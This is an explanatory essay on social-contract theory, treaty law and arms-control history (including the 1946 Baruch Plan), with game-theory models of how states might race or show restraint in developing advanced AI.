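# Social contracts and treaties as tools for governing transformative technologies

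## Background: social contracts, treaties and transformative technologies

Social contracts and treaties are agreements in which people or states accept limits on their own conduct. They are relevant to powerful technologies, from nuclear fission to artificial intelligence (AI), because each state can gain by developing a technology that can endanger everyone, and no higher authority can make states stop.

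Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (AP, 2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and the Chinese stockpile at more than 600. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and repeated a 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). That morning, Donald Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building warheads, but that China had responded by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own, which he said was hard for him to do. Two citizens in a similar dispute could go to court, but the closest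 equivalent for these three states is the UN Security Council, where each holds a veto.

### The social contract

A social contract is an actual or imagined agreement among people that explains why they should accept common rules or a common authority. Philosophers usually start from a state of nature, in which no common authority can make or enforce rules, and ask what people there would have reason to agree to. The four writers who most shaped the idea as it is now understood used it for different purposes.

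Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), wanted to explain why anyone would submit to a ruler at all. Without one, he argued, even peaceable people have reason to strike first, since none of them can be sure of the others. So they agree, each with each, to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement. (Hobbes thought that sovereigns themselves remain in this condition toward one another.)

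John Locke was less gloomy about life without government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), people already have rights and a moral law, but they lack settled legislation, an impartial judge and someone to enforce judgments. They consent to a government that provides these things, and may replace it if it breaks its side of the agreement.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how a person can live under laws and still be free, obeying only himself. He answered that citizens must make the laws together, for the common good. In his view, an agreement to obey a master is not valid, even if people enter it willingly.

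In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated the social contract as a thought experiment rather than a historical event. People choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Since nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, Rawls considered whatever they would choose to be fair.

Hobbes's question is mainly about motive, and the other three are more about legitimacy. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other, because people keep to unfair bargains when they fear the alternative enough and refuse fair ones when they doubt that others will keep their side.

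### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Unlike most social contracts, it has a text, signatures and a date. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for making one.

Governments first negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, and then states sign it. In most large treaties, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force, once the conditions set in its text are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

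The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 but took effect only on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. A state can sign a treaty and go decades without ratifying it. As of August 2024, Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed the convention but not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some, including the United States, have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

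A treaty in force binds its parties under the rule of *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Each party must perform its obligations in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking them. States that never joined have no obligations under the treaty. The rule does not provide an enforcer, and in that respect a treaty resembles the promises that Hobbes thought people in a state of nature could not rely on.

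### Transformative and dual-use technologies

A transformative technology is one powerful enough to change the economy, the balance of power or the risk of catastrophe worldwide. Such technologies are hard to restrict partly because they tend to be dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and dangerous ones.

Uranium enrichment is the standard nuclear example of dual use. Centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for ordinary reactor fuel, and the same kind of machine can raise it to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. In biology, a laboratory that grows a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine uses much of the equipment and skill that a weapon-maker would need. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention were still arguing over this overlap in August 2026. Some wanted easier access to materials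 and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others defended their right to restrict transfers that might contribute to weapons, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In AI, a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them.

Dangerous and useful applications are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Negotiators can distinguish a warhead from a power station, but the same AI model file may be both dangerous and useful. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies with many uses outside war, and pointed out that private industry does most of the development.

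How far a technology's civilian and military uses can be separated affects what a treaty can reasonably limit. In Lamberth and Scharre's classification, arms control agreements may restrict access to the underlying technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. They may also ban a weapon without restricting the technology, cap the number of weapons, or regulate only their use in war.

### The agreements that serve for comparison

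Most of the relevant experience comes from the arms treaties in the table below and three environmental agreements. The environmental agreements pose a similar difficulty to the arms treaties, since each country bears the burden of its own restraint while all countries share the benefit.

| Agreement | Year | What it limits | Who inspects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised nuclear-weapon states | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), chiefly in states without nuclear weapons | In force; no agreed outcome at the last three review conferences |
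| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Bans development, production and stockpiling | Nobody | In force, 189 parties; verification under negotiation before a 2027 review |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Bans development, production, stockpiling and use | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | In force; inspectors still at work in Syria |
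| US-Russian strategic arms treaties | SALT I 1972, START I 1991, New START 2010 | Numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, later also warheads | The two parties, by satellite and, from START I, on site | New START expired in February; no successor |
| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | Production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances; since a 2016 amendment also HFC refrigerants | No inspectorate; parties report data to a UN secretariat | In force; all UN members are parties |
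| Kyoto Protocol | Adopted 1997, in force 2005 | Greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries | Expert teams review national reports | Legally in force; its last emission limits ended in 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | Adopted 2015, in force 2016 | No common cap; each party sets its own target | Expert teams review national reports | In force; the United States left for a second time in January |

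The fact that an agreement is legally in force is weak evidence that it works well. The Kyoto Protocol is still in force but limits no country's emissions. The NPT still binds its members, although its four-week review conference in New York in April and May 2026 ended without agreement on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the sharpest dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which the American delegation insisted on and Iran rejected. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Members still affirmed their general support for the treaty, so the failure suggests disagreement among them more than a wish to leave.

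Chemical inspection has a mixed record in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW teams did not verify the destruction of 42 other aerial bombs until August 2026, well after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, whose government had never declared them (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Inspectors with a legal mandate had worked in the country for years while part of the arsenal stayed hidden, and a change of government did much to reveal it.

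The strategic arms treaties have fared worst. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*), and the treaty expired three years later. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those months have passed, and the Shenzhen meeting set no limits to replace the treaty. No treaty restricts the development of advanced AI, and governments have so far mostly exchanged declarations and promises to talk.

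### What a historical comparison can show

When writers on AI discuss catastrophic risk, they draw on nuclear history more than on any other precedent. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz searched academic databases and the web and reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear domain to learn about governing AI. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

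Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons point to many differences. AI is software and spreads more easily than plutonium. Private firms lead its development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from early on. AI is also progressing faster, and no event has produced agreement about its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts these differences but mainly argues that much of the literature does not depend on the two technologies being alike.

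Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects deters a bid for dominance. Others look for warnings in failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which states would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American superiority, and they expect rivals to react the same way to an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Nuclear history can also widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 statesmen seriously considered schemes of international control that would normally have looked naive.

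Some of these uses provide stronger evidence than others. A borrowed concept may clarify a question about AI without answering it, and the schemes of the 1940s show that leaders can consider radical control, though none of them was adopted. The Baruch lesson seems more reliable because it depends on how states regard a rival's advantage and very little on the physics of the bomb. Hatz's sample is also somewhat biased in favour of the nuclear comparison, since she included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, which people who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written. Even so, many of the 43 works express scepticism about copying particular institutions, and an "IAEA for AI" receives heavy criticism.

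History can also support more than one reading. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and judged their success limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded more firmly that secrecy would not give a leading AI project much time for safety work, because its rivals would stay close behind. Ord also warned that history does not directly show what would otherwise have happened. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the early nuclear period is a single case with a possibly biased record.

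Studying other treaties helps with the problem of relying on a single case. Lamberth and Scharre compare chemical and nuclear weapons and observe that states have largely given up chemical weapons, the less terrible of the two. They attribute this to military value, since nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically and chemical weapons are not. This explanation is plausible, and nobody could have reached it from the nuclear case alone, but the two weapons also differ in other ways. Any collection of treaties is still biased because it leaves out every weapon on which states never reached agreement, and arms control is, in Lamberth and Scharre's words, "the exception, rather than the rule".

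## Whether states live in a state of nature

Hobbes's argument for government, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, offers one explanation of why arms control is uncommon. He was writing mainly about people and mentioned states only in passing, but later writers have applied the argument to states, and some have concluded that only a world government could make the most powerful technologies safe. Whether that follows depends largely on how closely states resemble the people Hobbes described.

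### From equality to a common power

Hobbes begins with the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, neither has reason to give way, and they become enemies.

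Competition of this kind leads people to fight for gain. Distrust, which Hobbes called "diffidence", leads them to fight for safety. A farmer with good land knows that others may band together to take it, and whoever takes it will then face the same danger. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", or overpowering others before they become a threat. He thought this was true even if only a few people enjoy conquest, because the rest would not last long if they only defended themselves. People also fight for glory, over slights to their reputation.

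Course notes from Pomona College explain how fear can create more fear. Suppose A does not want to fight, but B believes that A feels insecure and sees an advantage in surprise. B then has a reason to strike first.

This motive depends on the chance *p* that a neighbour will attack someone who waits, the loss *L* if the neighbour strikes first, and the loss *S* from striking first oneself. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so striking first is safer when *p* is greater than *S*/*L*. If a surprise attack means death (a loss of 100) and striking first means a loss of 20 from risk and injury, striking first is safer for anyone who judges the chance of attack to be above 20 percent. The neighbour can make the same calculation, and he has more reason to strike if he knows how low the other's threshold is.

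By "war" Hobbes meant the whole period in which people are known to be willing to fight, including the time between battles. Nobody in that condition can farm, build or trade with confidence, so people agree to set up a common power that punishes attackers. Grewal (2016), in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, follows the historian Richard Tuck in stressing that this sovereign also replaces everyone's private judgments about threats with a single judgment. Hobbes's people are more fearful than aggressive, and they come to blows because each decides for himself what threatens him.

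### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that a state of nature had ever existed. His surest example was kings, who at all times stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. The passage is a classic source of the domestic analogy, the inference that what holds for individuals without a government also holds for states without a world government.

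According to Grewal, Tuck suspects that early modern philosophers looked at princes first and then imagined individuals living as princes did. If so, the resemblance between states and Hobbes's individuals is poor evidence for the analogy, because philosophers modelled the individuals on states.

The full analogy holds that individuals and states share both a problem and a remedy, but Hobbes asserted only the shared problem. He never proposed a sovereign over sovereigns, although any educated European of his time knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole world. He gave a reason in the sentence after he compared kings to gladiators. By keeping up their guard, kings "uphold thereby, the industry of their subjects", so the misery of individuals without government does not follow. People can work and trade behind a defended frontier even while their rulers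 are, in Hobbes's sense, at war.

In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), the political theorist Hedley Bull suggested a further reason. People form commonwealths partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders. Bull also noticed a gap in Hobbes's theory. Because Hobbes allowed people to submit to any conqueror who could protect them, he left them no good reason to resist one who was close to ruling the world.

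Grewal reads Hobbes more hopefully, arguing that a "well-ordered commonwealth" would cure both civil and foreign war because its citizens would lose much of the fear and love of glory that lead to fighting. Hobbes did compare war as a source of income to gambling, which leaves most people poorer. A world of such commonwealths would not need a global sovereign. Bull, by contrast, thought that all-powerful states make international peace harder to attain and that Hobbes accepted this because he considered civil war worse.

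Bull's account seems the safer reading of Hobbes, because Grewal concedes that his own reconstruction is speculative and Hobbes never described a world of well-ordered commonwealths. In both accounts, though, Hobbes could do without a world sovereign partly because the states of his day could protect their subjects from one another, and a new weapon might change that.

### From nuclear weapons to world government

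After 1945 a number of writers thought that one had. Hans Morgenthau, a leading figure in the realist school, which sees world politics as a struggle for power among states, came to support a world state because of the danger of nuclear war. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), named the general line of reasoning the "Nuclear World Government Argument" and described it as an international version of Hobbes's case against anarchy. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

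1. Where no common power can make and enforce rules, even those who want peace have reason to fear attack and to prepare for it, or to attack first.
2. No common power stands over states.
3. With nuclear weapons, war between states could be as disastrous for them as violent death is for a person.
4. Only a common power strong enough to make and enforce laws can remove this danger.
5. Life under such a power would be less bad than life with the danger.
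6. States therefore have reason to set up a world government.

In a book on deterrence published the same year, Kavka judged world government plainly unrealistic. He also ruled out unilateral disarmament in the face of the Soviet threat, and saw mutual disarmament as the only sensible long-term goal. Until that was achieved, he considered deterrence morally permissible, provided that both sides sincerely pursued disarmament. His judgment about world government concerns feasibility, so someone could accept it and still think that states would be better off under one.

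The political scientist Michael Williams has pointed out a problem with comparing states to Hobbes's individuals. If the comparison holds, states should be able to agree on a common ruler as individuals do. If they cannot, because none trusts the others to keep the bargain, it is hard to see how individuals ever managed it. One reply is that individuals seldom did. Most states grew out of conquest or slow consolidation, and Hobbes recognised commonwealths founded by force. But founding a world government by force would require the war its advocates want to prevent.

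Nuclear weapons also affect Hobbes's calculation differently from what the argument suggests. They greatly increase the loss from being attacked, but if the victim can retaliate, they also increase the loss from attacking. Suppose a government would lose 100 if it were struck first and 90 if it struck first. It would then have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking made sense. As long as each side's forces can survive a surprise attack, nuclear weapons can thus make one less tempting, even though they can make war much worse.

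Advocates of world government can answer that a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 80 years is about 55 percent. Eighty years without one would not be surprising even at that level of risk, so the record since 1945 is only modest evidence that deterrence is safe. The advocates' central claim, as the historian Campbell Craig described it in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), is that only a world government can solve global problems, though they do not expect it to do so easily.

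### The same argument for advanced AI

Some writers have extended this kind of reasoning to AI. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) mentions the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who focuses on AI and climate change. Sætra remarks that arguments like his own do not always examine in much detail how well the state of nature transfers to states. For AI, the argument would be that states race to develop dangerous systems because each fears a rival will get there first, that the race could end in catastrophe, and that only a common power could stop it with acceptable sacrifices.

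The absence of a common power is the easiest part to grant, given the American and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council.

Whether fear would drive states to race depends on what they think they would lose. The earlier formula applies if *p* is the chance that a rival races, *L* the loss from falling behind and *S* the loss from racing. A government that expects the leader to dominate the others might put *L* at 100 and *S* at 20, and would race if it thought the chance that its rival was racing was above 20 percent. If it came to believe that the race would probably end with an AI system that nobody controlled, it might put *S* at 80, and the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

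People in Hobbes's state of nature fear one another and have little to fear from their own weapons, whereas a government could lose control of its own superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). A government that was certain this would happen would not need a world sovereign to make it stop. The Hobbesian problem arises when governments are unsure of the danger, disagree about it, or expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

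The claim that a race could be catastrophic is less certain for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. But governments can want protection without being certain, and waiting for proof would be a poor policy if only a catastrophe could provide it.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only a common power could remove the danger. AI companies already live under governments that can regulate them. As long as only a few countries can build the most capable systems, those countries could do a great deal to reduce the danger through domestic law and an agreement among themselves. The case for a global authority would be stronger if costs fell enough for dozens of states, or small private groups, to build such systems.

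The hardest question is whether people would be better off under a world government than living with the danger it is meant to prevent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, and many governments have fallen when these people stopped obeying. A world government with very capable AI might need far fewer of them, so AI could make a global sovereign much more dangerous while also giving people a reason to want one.

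### Where states differ from persons

Several objections to the domestic analogy rest on states being unequal and hard to destroy. In an example from Pomona College, Canada and the United States face no security dilemma because the United States is so much more powerful. Spinoza noted that states are harder to surprise than individuals and that no one can destroy them in a single blow. If a state would lose only 40 in a surprise attack and would still lose 20 by striking first, the probability of attack above which striking first makes sense rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. Anarchy among states should then be much calmer than anarchy among individuals.

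Rolf (2013), in *Order and Justice on an International Scale*, replies that total war, nuclear weapons and international terrorism have left states unable to protect their citizens as standing armies did in the seventeenth century. Nuclear weapons also restore something like Hobbes's rough equality, since a poor country with a few warheads can threaten a superpower's cities. The objection therefore holds for most pairs of states, but it is weakest for the nuclear powers, which arms treaties most need to include.

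Rolf sees Hobbes's logic in the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority was a supranational body. But he thinks the world is too unlike Europe for the same logic to apply globally, and he does not recommend a world government.

Another objection is that states trade, exchange ambassadors and keep most of their agreements without any sovereign. Bull argued that they form an "anarchical society", which has common rules and institutions but no government. He even found most of its basic rules in Hobbes's "articles of peace", which set out how people in the state of nature can coexist.

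Sætra answers with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Other states condemned it, imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but none was willing to intervene directly. He adds that cooperation does not prove that states have left the state of nature, because Hobbes's individuals also form groups and alliances. What they lack is assurance that others will do their part. (A separate part of Hobbes's theory deals with whether they should keep their promises anyway.)

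This is fair to Hobbes's text but weakens the case for a world government. If a state of nature can contain centuries of trade and diplomacy, it is not obviously bad enough to justify giving up independence. The invasion is better evidence for Sætra, since the rules failed to prevent the kind of war they most clearly forbid. Still, other governments held back partly because Russia has nuclear weapons. A world government would have the same reason to hold back if a nuclear-armed member rebelled, so it would do better only if it had disarmed its members first.

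States also know more about one another than individuals in the state of nature do. Grewal points out that Hobbes made intelligence gathering the first requirement of a state's defence, ahead of forts and weapons. Since people in the state of nature strike first mainly because they are uncertain, better information should make states less inclined to do so. This seems right, but spies and satellites are more useful for counting missiles than for discovering intentions. Observing a data centre from the outside also probably reveals less than observing a missile silo. Inspectors could see more, but their access would reduce military secrecy somewhat.

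### Tyranny and the vulnerable world

The most serious objection to a world sovereign is that nobody could escape a bad one. Locke mocked the idea that people would take care to avoid harm from "polecats or foxes" and then think it safe to be "devoured by lions". A person who flees a tyrant today can sometimes find refuge abroad, and other states can outlast or defeat a tyrannical regime. A world government would leave no other state to take in its dissidents or rival it.

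*Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation* (Pavković, 2015) discusses the example of secession in response to Luis Cabrera, a political theorist who was sympathetic to world government but had warned that the cure "may well be worse than the disease". A world state created to abolish nuclear weapons could hardly let a region leave and rearm, so it might hold the region by force. That would bring back large-scale political violence, this time with no outside power able to restrain the stronger side.

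Advocates can reply that a world government could have a constitution, divided powers and protected rights. This reply has some force, since large federations have kept such limits for a long time. But Hobbes thought that dividing sovereign power would ruin it, so this is no longer quite his argument. An authority strong enough to disarm the United States and China would also be strong enough to ignore its own constitution, unless its members kept some means of resisting it, which would make disarmament less certain.

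The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that keeping the present system may be more dangerous still. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to police their own populations, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people's motives vary so much that someone would probably use almost any weapon.

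Bostrom imagines, for example, that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from everyday materials. Some people would use them, so every country would need extremely close policing to survive. In another scenario, major powers can destroy their rivals and have strong reason to strike first. Policing inside countries would not help there, because the governments themselves are the danger. In a third, a technology tempts very many actors to do slight damage that crosses borders and adds up to disaster, like a much worse form of global warming. The last two scenarios mainly require global governance, while the first requires policing, with global governance to bring in countries that refuse to police.

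Objections to the domestic analogy mostly do not affect Bostrom's argument, since it does not require states to resemble persons. The danger comes from the technology and from the number of actors who can use it. But his hypothesis is conditional, and nobody knows whether a technology that dangerous can be invented or how soon it would be. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger global governance and surveillance could also be dangerous, for example by entrenching tyranny. Both dangers are speculative and potentially permanent, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about which is greater. Bostrom's argument gives governments a good reason to develop ways of acting together quickly against a specific threat, which is a much smaller step than creating a general world sovereign in advance.

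### Federations and single-purpose authorities

Many proposals lie between the present system and a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern advocates of world government have generally wanted to change international institutions gradually rather than dismantle sovereign states wholesale.

Immanuel Kant's proposal is the best known. In a 1784 essay he argued that states, like individuals, must leave their lawless condition, and he proposed an international federation resembling a state. He later came to think that a federation of states would have to be different from a state, as Forsyth (1979) observes in *Thomas Hobbes and the external relations of states*. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a league of free republics that would secure peace among its members without ruling them. He reasoned that states already have legal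 constitutions, so others have no right to force them under a further one. He also feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

The league avoids global tyranny by having no coercive power, but this also makes it weak. Sætra reports the criticism that such a federation would differ little from the present system of states. Kant relied on republics being reluctant to fight, since their citizens would bear the burdens of war. This reluctance might reassure republics about one another, but it gives them much less reason to disarm while a powerful non-republic stays outside the league.

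A narrower proposal is to give a global authority real power over only one technology. The philosopher Francis Cheneval calls this supranationalisation and recommends it for nuclear weapons. States would keep their other powers, so they would give up less than under a comprehensive world government. Cheneval admits that the arrangement creates new risks but considers it the best long-term option. The authority would be hard to confine to one sector, because whoever controls the only nuclear weapons could use them to get its way on other matters. For a dual-use technology like AI, an authority might also have to supervise a large part of the economy to control the dangerous part.

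Campbell Craig thinks only a world state could solve the problem of nuclear weapons, but that states would refuse one that amounted to a *Pax Americana*, a peace run by the United States. The political scientist Daniel Deudney instead seeks a republican order in which states restrain one another without a ruler above them. The difficulty Craig describes had already come up in 1946 over the Baruch Plan, which covered only atomic energy.

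### The offer of 1946

At the time, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants to work out a system of international control. David Lilienthal led the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants published their report in March 1946.

The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all dangerous activities itself, including enrichment and the production of plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. The consultants rejected a simple ban with inspections because, if countries ran their own uranium plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to judge each plant's real purpose. Under the proposal, anyone else running an enrichment plant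 would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would alarm the others without gaining an overwhelming lead.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added "swift and sure" punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Under his version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working.

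Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect, then work out controls and penalties. The Soviet government objected to losing its veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where the United States and its allies had a majority. It also saw foreign ownership and inspection of its industry as interference in its internal affairs. Baruch's timetable would also have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the Americans still had the bomb.

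The United States had nearly the reverse objection to Gromyko's plan. It would have had to destroy its only atomic weapons in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. In July, during the talks, it tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which probably made agreement harder. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

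The 1946 negotiations over international control of atomic energy fit Hobbes's account of distrust fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and no higher power could guarantee that the second would follow. But the negotiations also count against the idea that a shared danger is enough to make states accept a common power. Both governments knew what atomic weapons could do, and the proposed authority would have governed only atomic energy, yet to Soviet leaders it still seemed too much like a sovereign that the United States would control.

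Dropping Baruch's demand on the veto, which was not in the consultants' report, would have met one Soviet objection but probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949.

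## What kind of problem an agreement has to solve

The failure of the 1946 talks has two possible explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union may each have wanted the bomb even if sure that the other would give it up. Or each may have been willing to do without the bomb if the other did too, but could not be sure that the other would. A treaty that solves the second problem may do nothing about the first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these problems.

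### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (racing, polluting, cheating) whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Trust does not help, because a side that is sure the other will hold back still gains by cheating. A treaty therefore has to be enforced with penalties or rewards that make cheating unprofitable, although fear of retaliation can partly replace these when the same states deal with each other repeatedly.

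The Montreal Protocol dealt with a problem of this kind by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), each country then wanted to join if it expected the others to.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone, but both sides prefer mutual cooperation. A treaty has to reassure each side, chiefly with evidence that the other is keeping its word. START I, with its on-site inspections, is a reasonable example if the American and Soviet governments both wanted fewer strategic nuclear weapons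 by then and mainly feared being cheated.

In a coordination game, the sides mostly want to make the same choice and care less about which one it is. They need only a common standard. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, reduced oil discharges by setting a technical standard for tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as more of the others adopted it. (Economists often call assurance games "coordination games" as well.)

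*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. This classification is common, but a change in the estimated danger alone can turn a race into a different game.

### How the danger changes the game

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their development of a technology or race. If both show restraint, each gains 6. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 0. If both race, each gains 5. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, in which case each state loses 20 instead of receiving these gains. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one state races and *r* if both do.

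When *q* is 0.05, a lone racer's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. The table gives the other expected values, calculated the same way.

| Probability of catastrophe | Both restrain | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.05, *r* = 0.1 | 6 | 8.5 | −1 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 | Assurance game |
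| *q* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −7.5 | Restraint is always better |

In the first row, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (8.5 instead of 6) or races (2.5 instead of −1), so both race and each gets 2.5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. In the second row, a state does better by holding back if its rival does, but racing limits its losses if the rival races. In the third row, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better by holding back even if its rival races.

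Once *q* exceeds about 13 percent, a state no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival. In the second row, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 percent likely to do the same, so the treaty has to raise confidence above that level.

The technology and the gains are the same in all three rows, and only the probabilities differ. Nobody can measure these in advance, so which game governments play depends on what they believe about the danger. If one government accepts the first row and the other accepts the second, the first government will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too, even though it would have preferred to avoid a race.

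### Formal models of AI races

In the best-known early model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, teams trade safety for speed, and the winner's level of caution determines the chance of disaster. Surprisingly, teams may take greater risks when they know more about their rivals' progress. The model assumes that the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the benefit of winning. Newer models drop this assumption, which makes more restraint possible.

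Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the simplest of these. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of developing it. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

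Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this is more than the shared cost *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, the advantage is worth 1.6, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 2 gives an assurance game. A country never does better by holding back when its rival accelerates, because a second accelerating country adds nothing to the cost.

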